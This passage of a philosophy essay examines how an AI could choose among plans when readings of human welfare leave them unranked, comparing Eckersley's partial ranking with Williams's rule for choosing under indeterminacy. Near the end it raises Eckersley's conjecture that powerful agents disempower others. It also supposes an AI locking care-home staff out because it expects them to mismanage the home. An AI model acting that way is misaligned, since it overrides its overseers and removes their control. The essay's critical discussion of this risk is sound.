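For a circle of four principles, at least one has a 25% chance or more of being broken. Probabilities suit someone who believes there is a correct ranking but doesn't know what it is. If nothing settles whether welfare is pleasure, it is unclear what a 70% probability that welfare is pleasure would mean. The partial ranking fits genuine indeterminacy better.

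But it doesn't settle what the AI should do about an unranked pair. Eckersley suggests that the AI might do nothing, ask people, choose randomly, look for a clearly better option, treat the options as equally good, or do research to break the tie, and he admits that none of these is ideal. Treating the options as equal is a mistake in the care home. If the companions and the minibus were equally good, a slightly better version of the companions would beat the minibus, but a version that scored 10, 1 and 2 would still be unranked against it. If doing nothing scores 2, 2 and 2, it is definitely worse than the minibus.

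### Choosing without compromise

Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, proposes a rule for such choices. A man called Alpha, who cares only about himself, is about to enter a machine, and nothing will settle whether Omega, the person who comes out, is Alpha. A broker offers him an investment that would make Omega rich, but Alpha would have to give up a final party. If Alpha is Omega, investing is worth 100 to him and refusing is worth 10. If he isn't, investing is worth −100 and refusing −90. Williams thinks Alpha shouldn't average these values, because whether he is Omega isn't a matter of chance. If it were, with even odds, investing would be worth 0 on average and refusing −40, so he could invest on that basis. Under Williams's rule, Alpha may do whatever is best on some reading of the case, and he should choose between those acts arbitrarily, with odds that match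 the share of readings that favour each one.

In the care home, the companions are best on one reading and the minibus on two. If the readings have equal weight, the AI should choose the companions with probability one third and the minibus with probability two thirds. It should never choose the expensive minibus. Its choice would also limit what it may do later. Alpha is not permitted to invest and then sell the investment back at a loss, because by investing he set aside the reading on which he isn't Omega. Likewise, an AI that has bought the minibus shouldn't trade it in at a loss next month to buy companions.

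The rule also forbids compromise. Williams gives the example of a patient for whom nothing settles whether he is alive or dead. Expensive treatment is best if he is alive, and no treatment is best if he is dead. A cheap, mediocre treatment isn't best in either case, so the doctor may not choose it, although it might be a sensible hedge if there were a fact about whether he was alive and she didn't know it.

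Suppose there is a fourth plan for the care home, with companions for an hour each evening and a few minibus trips, which scores 8, 4 and 5. It comes close to the best score in every column, and none of the other plans is definitely better, so Eckersley's partial ranking would leave it available. Williams's rule would exclude it, because the companions beat it on pleasure and the minibus beats it on the other two readings. That seems wrong for a system that plans other people's lives, especially as the same rule gives a one-in-three chance of companions that the residents don't want. A defender of the rule could reply that calling the fourth plan a good compromise assumes we can weigh a loss of pleasure against a gain in flourishing, which the indeterminacy was supposed to prevent.

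Williams also distinguishes choosing at random, which commits a person to one reading, from choosing to toss a coin, which is an attempt to stay neutral. On his account, under every reading, Alpha should not toss the coin. It is hard to see how to draw this distinction for software, which usually chooses at random by using a random number. Williams extends his approach to conflicts between a person's values in *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*, but in *Indeterminate Oughts* he says we cannot yet tell which approach to moral indeterminacy will turn out to be right.

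### The unranked choices

A partial ranking is enough to decide many cases. On every reading of human values, poisoning the residents is worse than feeding them, and most of the disasters that people fear from AI are worse than avoiding them. An AI that reliably avoided the definitely worse options would already be much safer than one that didn't.

But these are mostly choices that people find easy. The unranked ones tend to be those that people argue about, such as whether to keep someone content with a drug, or how many people there should be. They may also become more common as AI systems become more capable. Suppose that $n$ readings scored plans independently of one another and without ties. Two plans picked at random would be ranked with probability

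$$\frac{1}{2^{\,n-1}}$$

which is one in 4 for three readings and one in 512 for ten. In ordinary life the readings are far from independent, because food, company and health improve a life on all of them. A powerful system would have options that pull them apart, such as redesigning people's desires or replacing their friends. If the partial ranking is silent about those options, whoever chooses between them determines much of what the future is like.

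Eckersley hopes that uncertainty would restrain such a system. He conjectures that powerful agents with objectives that are open-ended and certain will nearly always try to disempower others, and that agents with uncertain objectives won't, unless the others probably threaten a wide range of objectives. He compares agents of the first kind to totalitarian movements that were sure they knew what was best. He hasn't proved either conjecture, and the exception in the second could be large. If the AI expects the staff to mismanage the home, locking them out might score 10 on pleasure, preferences and flourishing alike, in which case its doubts about what welfare is would give it no reason not to lock them out.

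His most attractive suggestion for the unranked cases is to ask people. The staff and residents may be as torn as the AI, but they can settle the matter by voting, much as a new rule settles an unclear case in a sport. They would still depend on the AI to tell them about the fourth plan.
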